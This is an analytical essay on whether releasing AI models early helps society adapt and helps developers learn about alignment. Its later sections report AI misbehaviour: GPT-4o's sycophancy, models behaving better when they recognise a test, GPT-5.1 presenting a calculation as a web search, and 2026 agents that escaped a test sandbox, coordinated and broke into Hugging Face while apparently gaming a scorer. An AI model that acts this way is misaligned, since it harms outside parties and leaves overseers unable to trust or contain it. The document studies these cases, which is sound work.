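Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". She explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that reaching a given level of capability is very expensive for the first developer and then gets cheaper every year, so attempts to keep it from bad actors permanently would become more invasive and less effective over time. A delay is still useful, because operators of critical infrastructure can use it to rework their security, and governments can use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective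 equipment. Toner names two ways to lengthen the buffer, neither of which involves selling the model early. One is to slow the spread of the capability, and the other is to forecast it sooner, for example with trials of how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon.

A new capability may also arrive before society has finished responding to the last one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the usual interval between important changes with the time needed to respond to one. If a response takes a year and a new capability arrives every four months, three responses have to be under way at once. Separate teams might manage that, but the two people who look after a small hospital's computers probably can't. The paper cautions that defences aren't necessarily falling behind when responses take longer than the interval, because existing safeguards may already cover the new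 behaviour.

Whether earlier release makes *W* longer depends on what decides when attackers get the capability. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and an open-weight developer will independently match it in December. Releasing in January rather than June then gives defenders eleven months instead of six, as the advocates argue. But suppose the open-weight developer catches up by studying the released model or training on its answers, and this takes six months. Defenders then get six months whichever date the company picks. Both things happen to some degree, and nobody has measured well how much each contributes.

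### What institutions did after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's launch. The draft attached duties to particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which didn't suit a chatbot with no fixed purpose. EU governments had already noticed the problem. The joint position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, contained provisions on general-purpose AI that were almost certainly drafted before it. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 by adding duties for developers of "foundation models", and negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models that December. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and those rules began to apply on 2 August 2025.

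So ChatGPT probably made the rules stricter, though it did not put the subject on the agenda. Under the rules, as AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* summarises them, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts by default as a systemic risk, and its developer has to evaluate it, reduce its risks and secure it against attack. These duties took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, too late for the models that had alarmed the legislators but five days before OpenAI released its next-generation model, GPT-5.

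Britain moved faster. In March 2023 its government published a policy paper on AI that proposed no new regulator. A month later it announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, and in November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States announced its own institute the same week. Britain probably would not have changed its mind so quickly without ChatGPT and GPT-4. But in 2024 Bernardi and colleagues cited reports that the British institute had not obtained frontier models before their release, partly because companies found it difficult to deal with institutes in several countries. By late 2026 it was testing OpenAI's strongest models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

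Schools had no warning of ChatGPT's release. New York City's school system blocked it on its networks in January 2023 and lifted the block in May. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, published guidance on generative AI that September, after students had been using chatbots for most of a school year. The release plainly caused these changes, and they came late, but the damage was mostly of a kind that schools could cope with. Advocates of early release predict that society will learn in this way, messily but with limited harm.

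In computer security, the warning came more from official tests and a restricted release than from consumer chatbots. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, were already paying for work to harden infrastructure before AI tools that find software flaws had spread. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders, was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 14 July the White House announced a clearinghouse to check flaws found with AI and pass them to the people who must fix them, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

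Public release seems to matter most for institutions that don't follow AI closely. Headteachers and prime ministers, like the rest of the public, had taken little notice of the models sold to software developers, but a free chatbot reached them within weeks. This is the best evidence for the adaptation argument. It supports releasing something the public can try, but is little help in deciding how often to release a stronger version.

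### Fast awareness, slow change

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023, and by October 2025 Altman put the number at 800 million. Businesses adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, 3.7 per cent of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, 5.4 per cent in February 2024 and about 9 per cent in mid-2025. The Bureau has since asked a broader question and got higher figures, but most firms still say they don't use AI.

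Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", think slow adoption is reassuring about jobs because firms have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new capability affects many workers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that misuse is different because attackers don't have to do any of this. A criminal can use a new model on the day it appears, while the company he attacks is still negotiating a contract for it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) also warns that defenders often adopt AI cybersecurity tools later than attackers do. Releasing a model early to everyone at once may therefore help attackers first.

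### How long is the window?

The window for adapting roughly ends when an open-weight model matches a closed one, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The window has shortened. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that in 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months.

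AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability, using 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier, and on the long attacks it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap for the later GLM-5.3 using Epoch's cyber index.

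The real window may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares private and public tests and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI also warned that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, significantly below the latest frontier systems.

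Other evidence points to a shorter gap between restricted and open-weight models. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, tested how well models could break into simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reported in Romanian that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives at $17 to $46 an attempt, while an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent at $2 to $3. *Model Panic*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, argues that security firms obtained results comparable to those of Mythos within weeks using older open-weight models. That comparison may overstate the older models' abilities, since a firm that knows where a flaw lies has far less searching to do.

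*Who Does Withholding Delay?* also distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time a particular group takes to find a substitute, and from the time before anyone uses the substitute in an attack or installs a defence. A skilled criminal gang might get round a closed model's safeguards on the first day, while a careless one might not notice a new open-weight model for a year.

### A worked timeline

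Suppose the window starts in early April 2026, when selected defenders got Mythos Preview, and the lag of four to seven months applies to that model. Suppose also that a defender needs a month to find a serious flaw with the model's help, and that the software's maker needs ninety days to repair it, which is the deadline security researchers commonly set before they publish a flaw. A careful customer installs the repair within a month, and a slow one takes six months.

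| What has to happen | Months from April 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models reach the same level | 4 to 7 | August to November 2026 |
| Careful customer has the repair | 5 | September 2026 |
| Slow customer has the repair | 10 | February 2027 |
| New law, at the speed of California's SB 53 | 12 | April 2027 |
| New rules, at the speed of the EU's after ChatGPT | 32 | December 2028 |

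California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety information about their strongest models, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect a year later, after an earlier bill had failed. On these assumptions, careful customers may or may not be ready in time, but slow customers and both kinds of law will not be. Six months is a plausible guess for slow customers. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack 59 days before the attack struck in May 2017. NotPetya exploited the same flaw 46 days after WannaCry, and *Asymmetry by Design* puts the damage from the two attacks in the billions of dollars.

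If the true lag is twice as long, eight to fourteen months, the slow customer and a quick law both have a reasonable chance of being in time, but EU-style rules would still come far too late. Passing a law before it is needed avoids this problem, so the table is evidence against waiting for a warning to start legislating, not against legislation itself. Telling defenders about a model's abilities sooner would also help. AI Futures Notes says Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, and defenders who had learned of its abilities then would have gained more than a month.

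AI capabilities keep advancing during the repairs. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run, less than eight months after Mythos beat the weakly defended one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution. The network had no security staff to respond, the models' safeguards were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to look again at their risk assessments, which meant that reviews done in the spring were already out of date.

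Defenders may not use the time they get to prepare. Lawfare compares wasting that time to China's zero-Covid policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. Many elderly people went unvaccinated, the vaccines were weaker than Western mRNA ones, and a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the lag could give defenders a useful head start, but leaves open who counts as a defender. The hospitals and small firms that most need a head start are seldom among a company's partners.

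### The fire alarm

Some advocates hope that early systems will frighten people into acting, which Alexander calls the fire alarm argument. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users in February 2023, nobody got hurt and people laughed it off. He supposes that a stronger AI will one day do something frightening, perhaps killing a few people with a drone. Everyone would then agree that AI is dangerous, more talented researchers would turn to alignment, and rival laboratories might reach a truce more easily. It would be much better for such an incident to happen five years before a misaligned superintelligence can build superweapons than five months before.

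The difference matters because, on the timeline above, five years is enough for even the EU to legislate, while five months isn't enough for California. But the argument works only if early release moves the scare forward more than it moves the catastrophe. Releasing a finished model sooner could do that by exposing an alarming flaw without hastening the next model, but faster development might move both together. Alexander doubts that everyone would play their part, including governments, which might ignore a crisis or make it worse.

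In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies' systems, which served as something like a warning. The incident provoked a much stronger response than Bing had, but OpenAI itself paused training and proposed the limits on superintelligence, and the California attorney general's lawsuit concerns only one company. The agents were also experimental, so the scare would have happened even if no product had been on sale.

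People may get used to the warnings that early releases provide. In December 2022, 38 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI. The figure was 52 per cent in August 2023 and 50 per cent in June 2025. Concern rose sharply in ChatGPT's first months, then stayed about the same as the models became far more capable. This suggests that people may react to a series of small steps only at the beginning.

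Industry can also resist the regulation that early release prompts. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the EU's planned duties for foundation models with self-regulation. France had a promising developer in Mistral, founded only that April. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required precautions against catastrophic harm, and the governor vetoed it. A narrower law, SB 53, followed a year later. If early products create companies with money to lose, releasing them early both alerts society to the risks and funds lobbying against regulation.

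Lobbying is only part of the explanation. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the American government's procedures and the number of people who can block its decisions. They noted in 2026 that Washington had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Pressure from a frightened public would face the same obstacles.

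Early products may also prepare people for the wrong dangers. AI Futures Notes criticizes much of the new regulation, including the EU's rules and the transparency reports under SB 53, for taking effect when a model goes on the market, while the more serious risk may come from models that companies use privately for research. SB 53 does also require large developers to tell the state about their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. One would expect this emphasis on products from legislators who first encountered AI as a consumer product, but the OpenAI break-ins happened during internal use.

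AI Futures Notes argues that a large gap between internal and public models leaves society even less able to understand and react, and that showing a model to a few chosen partners misses most of the benefit of letting everyone see what it can do. It doesn't conclude that products should come later. Its argument is a good reason to keep the public informed about the strongest systems, but a weaker reason to think the public could then control them. Toner thinks people know how to adapt when a new technology puts powerful tools into the wrong hands, because they have done it many times. She is much less hopeful that the same approach would work with machines more capable than people, which they have never had to adapt to.

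## What does real-world use teach about alignment that testing does not?

Adapting to AI is a job for the public and its institutions. The remaining benefit in OpenAI's argument, evidence about alignment, goes to the developer, which sees how its product fails and is supposed to use what it learns to build the next model. The case for this benefit rests largely on arithmetic.

Suppose a model has a fault that turns up in one conversation out of 100,000. If the fault occurs with probability *p* in each conversation and a developer runs *n* test conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once is

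1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a model has a fault that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations. A developer who runs 5,000 test conversations has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once, the developer needs roughly 3/*p* conversations, where *p* is the probability of the fault in each conversation, or 300,000 here. After release, if people hold 10 million conversations a day with the model, they reach that number in about 43 minutes, and the fault occurs about a hundred times a day.

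The table applies the same calculation to rarer and more common faults, and includes a staged release in which only 1 per cent of users get the model.

| Fault occurs once in | Chance that 5,000 tests show it | Release to 1 per cent of users | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations | 99 per cent | 100 times a day | 10,000 times a day |
| 100,000 conversations | 5 per cent | once a day | 100 times a day |
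| 10 million conversations | 0.05 per cent | once in 100 days | once a day |
| 10 billion conversations | 0.00005 per cent | once in 270 years | once in 2.7 years |

Full release is clearly better than a small trial only for finding faults as rare as about one in 10 million. A trial with 1 per cent of users would probably reveal a one-in-100,000 fault within three days, and far fewer people would run into it in the meantime.

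Real-world use stops helping with the rarest faults, at the bottom of the table. A developer that replaces its model every four months has about an 11 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-10-billion fault before the replacement. If the fault is helping somebody make a biological weapon, the first sighting is itself the disaster. A clean record is also limited evidence of safety. After four months and 1.2 billion conversations without an incident, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 400 million, which at that volume would still allow an incident every forty days.

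The calculation treats test conversations as a random sample of real ones, which understates what testing can find. Testers can target the faults they suspect. If they think a model gives bad advice about mixing medicines, they can write 5,000 questions about medicines and, in an afternoon, find a fault that is very rare in ordinary use. Real use is better for finding faults that nobody thought to look for.

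The calculation also overstates how well real use reveals faults, because a fault can occur without anyone noticing it. If one affected user in a thousand complains, a hundred occurrences a day produce one complaint every ten days, and the company has to pick it out from all the others. Users seldom complain when a chatbot agrees with them, although they post screenshots when it insults them.

### What OpenAI learned from selling GPT-3

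OpenAI first tried this on a large scale in June 2020, when it let outside developers build applications on GPT-3. It said at launch that it could not anticipate every consequence, so it began with a private trial. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company found in the first two years.

OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, meaning organised propaganda, and had written its rules and built its detection systems with such dangers in mind. It stopped hundreds of people and groups who were misusing GPT-3, but many of them had other aims, such as sending spam for dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies with the model. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because human propagandists had written long articles. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company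 came to think that short posts boosting misleading material might be the bigger risk.

Published safety tests were also a poor guide to real-world use. Some measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while others used multiple-choice questions or prompts that looked nothing like what customers typed. OpenAI built its own programs to detect hate speech, erotic content and other banned material, then used them to filter the training text for later models. The argument for early release needs only this sequence, in which a failure in use leads to a remedy in the next model.

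Most of these lessons came while developers still had to join a waiting list, so they support a restricted release at least as well as an open one. They also concern misuse more than alignment, because a model that writes spam for a spammer is doing what its user intends.

OpenAI could count only the misuse it caught. A clumsy spammer is easier to catch than a skilled propagandist, but even spammers can escape notice. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes AkiraBot, a program that used an OpenAI model to write a different advertisement for each website it targeted. OpenAI had evidence of this in the data from its millions of users, but AkiraBot ran for four months before SentinelLabs, the research arm of a security company, noticed it and told OpenAI, which closed the account.

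### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it insisted that the year was still 2022, or threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked to it for two hours, and it told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft explained that conversations of fifteen or more questions could confuse the chatbot, and that it had not fully foreseen people using it for entertainment. On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions.

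Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The claim is hard to accept as it stands, because a tester can also talk to a chatbot for two hours. Microsoft had already tried an earlier version on users in India, and one of them had complained about its rudeness on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022. Real use had revealed the fault before the launch, but nobody acted on the complaint. The public launch forced Microsoft to deal with the problem, and the company had a remedy in place ten days after opening the service.

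In February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after it behaved erratically in long ones, but the limit did not make the model itself any steadier. In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The details of the two cases differ, but chatbot developers could have learned from the first that long conversations needed separate testing.

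### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains why it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

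The flattery came partly from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, an answer's score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

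Before the launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of check.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Met OpenAI's bar, but dealt mostly with harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions | Users liked it |

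OpenAI launched the new version because users had reacted well to it. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

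Expert testers had already seen signs of this fault, so it is a weaker example than it seems of users finding something that tests had missed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Khaleej Times' reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal messaging channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. It adds that the danger of models that pursue human approval above all else was already well known. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the expert testers.

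The A/B test was a form of real-world use, but its result was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. The thumbs-up data that probably helped cause the problem also came from real use. So OpenAI had plenty of contact with its users, and some of what it learned from them made the model worse. Watching users is informative only if the company measures the right thing and is willing to act against their immediate preferences, which also affect its income. The Decoder reports that managers approved the update to prioritize engagement, whereas OpenAI's account cites positive signals from users, though both may refer to the same numbers.

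Real use revealed a change in what people wanted from the product, which no laboratory could have done. OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. But there were signs before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) says that in March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The *New York Times*, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, concluded that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening". When the company withdrew the update, it went back to the March version, which according to The Decoder was also sycophantic.

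Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also decided that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and it planned an early trial that users could join to give feedback.

The next model, GPT-5, did better on OpenAI's measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, claims significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy". On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor, according to passages quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In an early trial with real users, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. In October, after OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported 65 to 80 per cent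 fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations.

So the lesson did carry over to a new model within about four months, at least by OpenAI's own measurements. *GPT-5s Are Alive* cautions that training against obvious flattery may produce a subtler kind that is harder to notice, but still considers that a large improvement in the short run. OpenAI also faced the same commercial pressure as before, and The Decoder notes that the company brought back a warmer tone in October.

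### Models that behave differently under test

Real use may also reveal behaviour that testing misses when the model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. Running more test cases does not solve this problem.

Models can often recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a small group of people. The same year, Anthropic reported that the output of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the conversations run by an automated auditor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test,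 the model's behaviour got worse in some cases, so its good results in those tests had depended partly on detecting them.

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way around the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last reply, and had a new model answer in its place. The conversations were real, and the new model seldom treated them as tests. The researchers found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web-browsing tool as a calculator but presented the result as if it had searched the web.

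Records of how people used an older model let the developer examine a new one in realistic conditions before anyone outside has access to it. This is probably the best evidence that earlier releases can help with alignment. The method needs an older product with many users, but it does not need the new model to be released early. It will work less well as models take on new kinds of work, because chatbot records contain few examples of an agent working alone for a week.

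The hardest case is a model that behaves badly only when it has a good chance of getting away with it. It would behave well in tests and in ten million ordinary conversations a day, because a task like helping with a cover letter gives it no such chance. Neither tests nor a spotless record in use would then reveal the problem. Nobody has shown that such a model would arise in ordinary training. Christiano wrote in 2023 that how likely this kind of deception was to survive simple countermeasures was a completely open empirical question, and that the existing arguments made it plausible but did not show it was 90 per cent likely.

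### Soares's objections

Altman sent a draft of his 2023 essay to Nate Soares, who at the time ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Soares praised several passages but disagreed with the central one. After the essay came out, he published his comments along with blunter versions of them.

Soares did not think that repeatedly releasing weak systems would help with the situation Altman feared, in which people have only one chance to get something right. He thought that situation would require much more, and that no leading company was on course to have what was needed. In his view, the decisive test comes when a system is strong enough to defeat its makers. Weaker systems cannot provide that test, so practice on them does not help solve the main problem.

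He also expected sharp changes in AI ability that had almost nothing to do with whether companies released their products gradually. He said he was stating this expectation, not arguing for it, so his comments give a reader who expects smooth progress no reason to change their mind. OpenAI later said it had come to see AGI as one point in a series, which directly contradicts his assumption, and nobody could settle the disagreement in 2023.

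Soares also objected that, even if progress is smooth, companies can learn a great deal by studying what happens inside the models they already have. He thought research on abilities was so far ahead of alignment research that, if work on abilities stopped, alignment researchers would have many years of catching up to do. On that view, alignment research lacks time and researchers, and releasing a new product provides neither. He suspected that the case for constant release was a rationalisation for continuing enjoyable work on stronger AI.

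Alexander reported in 2023 that alignment researchers already had enough to study, which supports the point about catching up. In contrast, Christiano, defending RLHF, thought that researchers learn more by building a basic solution and watching how it fails than by arguing about how it might fail, and that the field was taking weak arguments too seriously. He also expected "the great majority of effective safety work" to come when people work with systems much closer to being dangerous, because only those will show interesting kinds of deception and cheating on the training signal.

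Both men could be right, since weak models may offer plenty to study even if studying strong ones is more valuable. But Christiano's view is awkward for advocates of early release. If most useful work comes late, losing a few months at the beginning does little harm, as he argued, but the lessons from early products also have little value. Neither view has much bearing on whether labs need to sell the models they study. Christiano and his colleagues did their main work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, before OpenAI had a popular chatbot.

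### Do the lessons carry over?

OpenAI has cautioned that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". It also wrote in 2025 that when it could not observe dangerous behaviour in the real world, it would look for it by testing models in secure environments with restricted capabilities. So even the leading advocate of iterative deployment doesn't rely on it for every kind of failure.

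In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a response to that document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that releasing models was helpful on balance for now, but he thought OpenAI's picture of smooth progress was much too strong. He listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible cases in which something new became possible fairly suddenly. He expected the most important changes to come later, when a safety method stops working at about the same time as the model becomes capable enough for the failure to matter, because greater capability is a key cause of both. He supported the policy only if companies use each release partly "to figure out when to stop".

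By late 2026, there was evidence on both sides of the dispute about continuity. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is close to Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. On this measure, no new model would have surprised a company that had watched the earlier ones.

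Progress in hacking was less even. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored above the earlier trend. An average over many abilities can rise steadily even when one of them jumps, and that one ability may be what matters for safety. A developer gets no experience of a breakout from a model slightly too weak to break out of its test environment.

Methods of supervision can also stop working. Since late 2024, developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Greg Brockman said at the *New York Times*' DealBook conference in November 2026 that this might become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. Years of experience with readable reasoning would then be little help in understanding models whose reasoning nobody can read.

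The cases so far suggest a rough rule that lessons about what people ask for, and about faults that many users meet, carry over from one model to the next. Lessons from GPT-3's misuse carried over into cleaner training data, and lessons from GPT-4o carried over to GPT-5, but those models did the same kind of work for the same kind of customer. Good behaviour in one model is a less reliable guide to the next. Altman seems to agree. In an interview with *Fortune*, reported by Mint, he said that no company had solved alignment, and that it made him nervous to hear of others who felt free to go on training because their model was "a nice guy".

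### Where the alarms of 2026 came from

In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had also found one another and coordinated their actions. Altman told *Fortune* that he was surprised and that the episode led to the "biggest single redirection" in the company's safeguards and policy. Later reports described agents reaching other outside systems, including government ones.

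No customer was using the model, so the incident was not discovered through release. It was not a success for testing in the usual sense either, because the agents did real damage to a company that had not agreed to take part. According to OpenAI's own report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, so somebody outside the company noticed first, as with the spam program.

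METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the attack and concluded that it seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. Researchers have known for years that models trained to get a high score sometimes exploit the scoring instead of doing the task. The same fault was still present, now in a system skilled enough to reach other people's computers. OpenAI had been selling agents since early 2025, so this was a fair test of whether experience with weaker products prepares a company for stronger ones, and the company was unprepared. A defender of early release could reply that OpenAI would have understood the logs more slowly and responded worse without that experience, but nothing published so far makes it possible to check this.

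This incident was behind Altman's claim at the DealBook conference that contact with reality is the only known way to make AI safe. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that he called the incident a complete mistake but argued that some risks emerge only when a product comes into contact with the outside world. The incident supports part of this argument. OpenAI had believed that its test environment would hold, and a simulation built on the same belief could not have shown otherwise. The incident also changed the company's priorities faster than years of written warnings had. Brockman said, according to TheWrap, that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August.

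But Altman's argument conflates two things that happened in July. OpenAI learned, mostly by observing a strong model, what it would do when it had the chance. The model also came into contact with an outside company, Hugging Face. If the environment had been better sealed and someone had been watching the agents' messages to one another, OpenAI might have seen them looking for a way out without letting them escape. The contact with Hugging Face proved that the danger was real, but it also harmed the company. California's lawsuit may settle how avoidable the breach was.

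OpenAI's next steps also fit badly with the claim that there is only one known way. It tightened its security and brought in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, to evaluate its systems. These measures let a developer contain a model or learn about it without releasing it. OpenAI's November proposal that developers show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems also fits the claim badly. Evidence from using such a system would come too late to meet that requirement, so it has to come from weaker models and from tests.

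Brockman defended the policy by recalling a debate at OpenAI before it first sold access to its models. According to Infobae, the alternative was to keep systems away from the real world until they were completely finished and then switch them on, which he called the most frightening world possible. He is probably right about that. But the GPT-3 trial that followed the debate was private, with a waiting list and rules about what customers could build, and OpenAI learned most of what its 2022 account describes from that trial. A developer can avoid releasing an untried system to the whole world and still limit each new model to a few thousand closely watched users for much longer than competition now encourages.

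## When does learning from deployment justify moving faster?

Developers learn things from real use that tests miss, but if the product is harmful, people suffer while the developers are learning. Economists have tried to work out how much harm a society should risk for that knowledge. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, set out the simplest model of this choice in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a January 2024 draft of an article published in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

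### The price of finding out

Gans divides the future into two periods, and in each one society chooses what share of people will use AI. If everyone uses it for a period, society gains a benefit *b*. If AI turns out to be harmful, society also suffers damage *d*, which is larger than *b*, so people who knew about the harm would not use it. At first nobody knows whether AI is harmful, and society puts the probability of harm at *μ*. Society values the second period slightly less than the first, so it multiplies that period's benefits and damage by a discount factor, *δ*.

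Suppose that *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and *δ* is 0.9. A society that could never learn anything would use AI if the benefit, 1, exceeded the expected damage, 4*μ*, which is true when the probability of harm, *μ*, is below 0.25.

Gans assumes instead that use brings harm to light. If AI is harmful, the chance that society finds out by the end of the first period equals the share of people who used it. Universal use settles the question, and no use teaches nothing. If society can also stop using AI after bad news, universal use in the first period is worth

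*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

The first two terms are the benefit and expected damage of the first period. The last is the benefit of the second, which society collects only if AI proves harmless. The sum is positive when

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*)

With these numbers the limit is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. At a probability of 0.3, for example, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. It then has a 70 per cent chance of a benefit worth 0.9, which adds 0.63, so the experiment is worth 0.43 overall. A society that ignored the chance to learn would turn AI down.

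(The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 0.61. That must be a slip. At a probability of 0.5, universal use loses 1 in the first period and gains only 0.45 in the second.)

A limited release doesn't help here. If the probability of harm starts at 0.3 and a fifth of people use AI without anything going wrong, the probability falls only to about 0.26. Society would still decline to go on, so the trial would have risked harm without any chance of changing the decision. This result depends on Gans's assumption that the chance of discovering harm is proportional to the number of users, which is doubtful for AI.

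### When society cannot go back

The calculation changes if early users can't give AI up. In Gans's irreversible case, use in the second period can't fall below its level in the first, even after society learns of the harm. If a share *x* of people start at once and the rest join later unless there is bad news, the plan is worth

(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*)

The first part is society's expected payoff if it learned nothing and everyone joined in the second period. The second part is the value of learning. It is zero when nobody starts early, because there is no news, and zero when everybody does, because the news comes too late to protect anyone. It is largest when half the people start early. At a probability of 0.25, the first part is zero, so the best share to start early is exactly half.

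The table shows the best policy for each range of probabilities. The row in which half of users can stop uses Gans's payoffs but is not in his paper.

| Case | Everyone should start at once | Some people should start | Nobody should start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | below 0.25 | never | above 0.25 |
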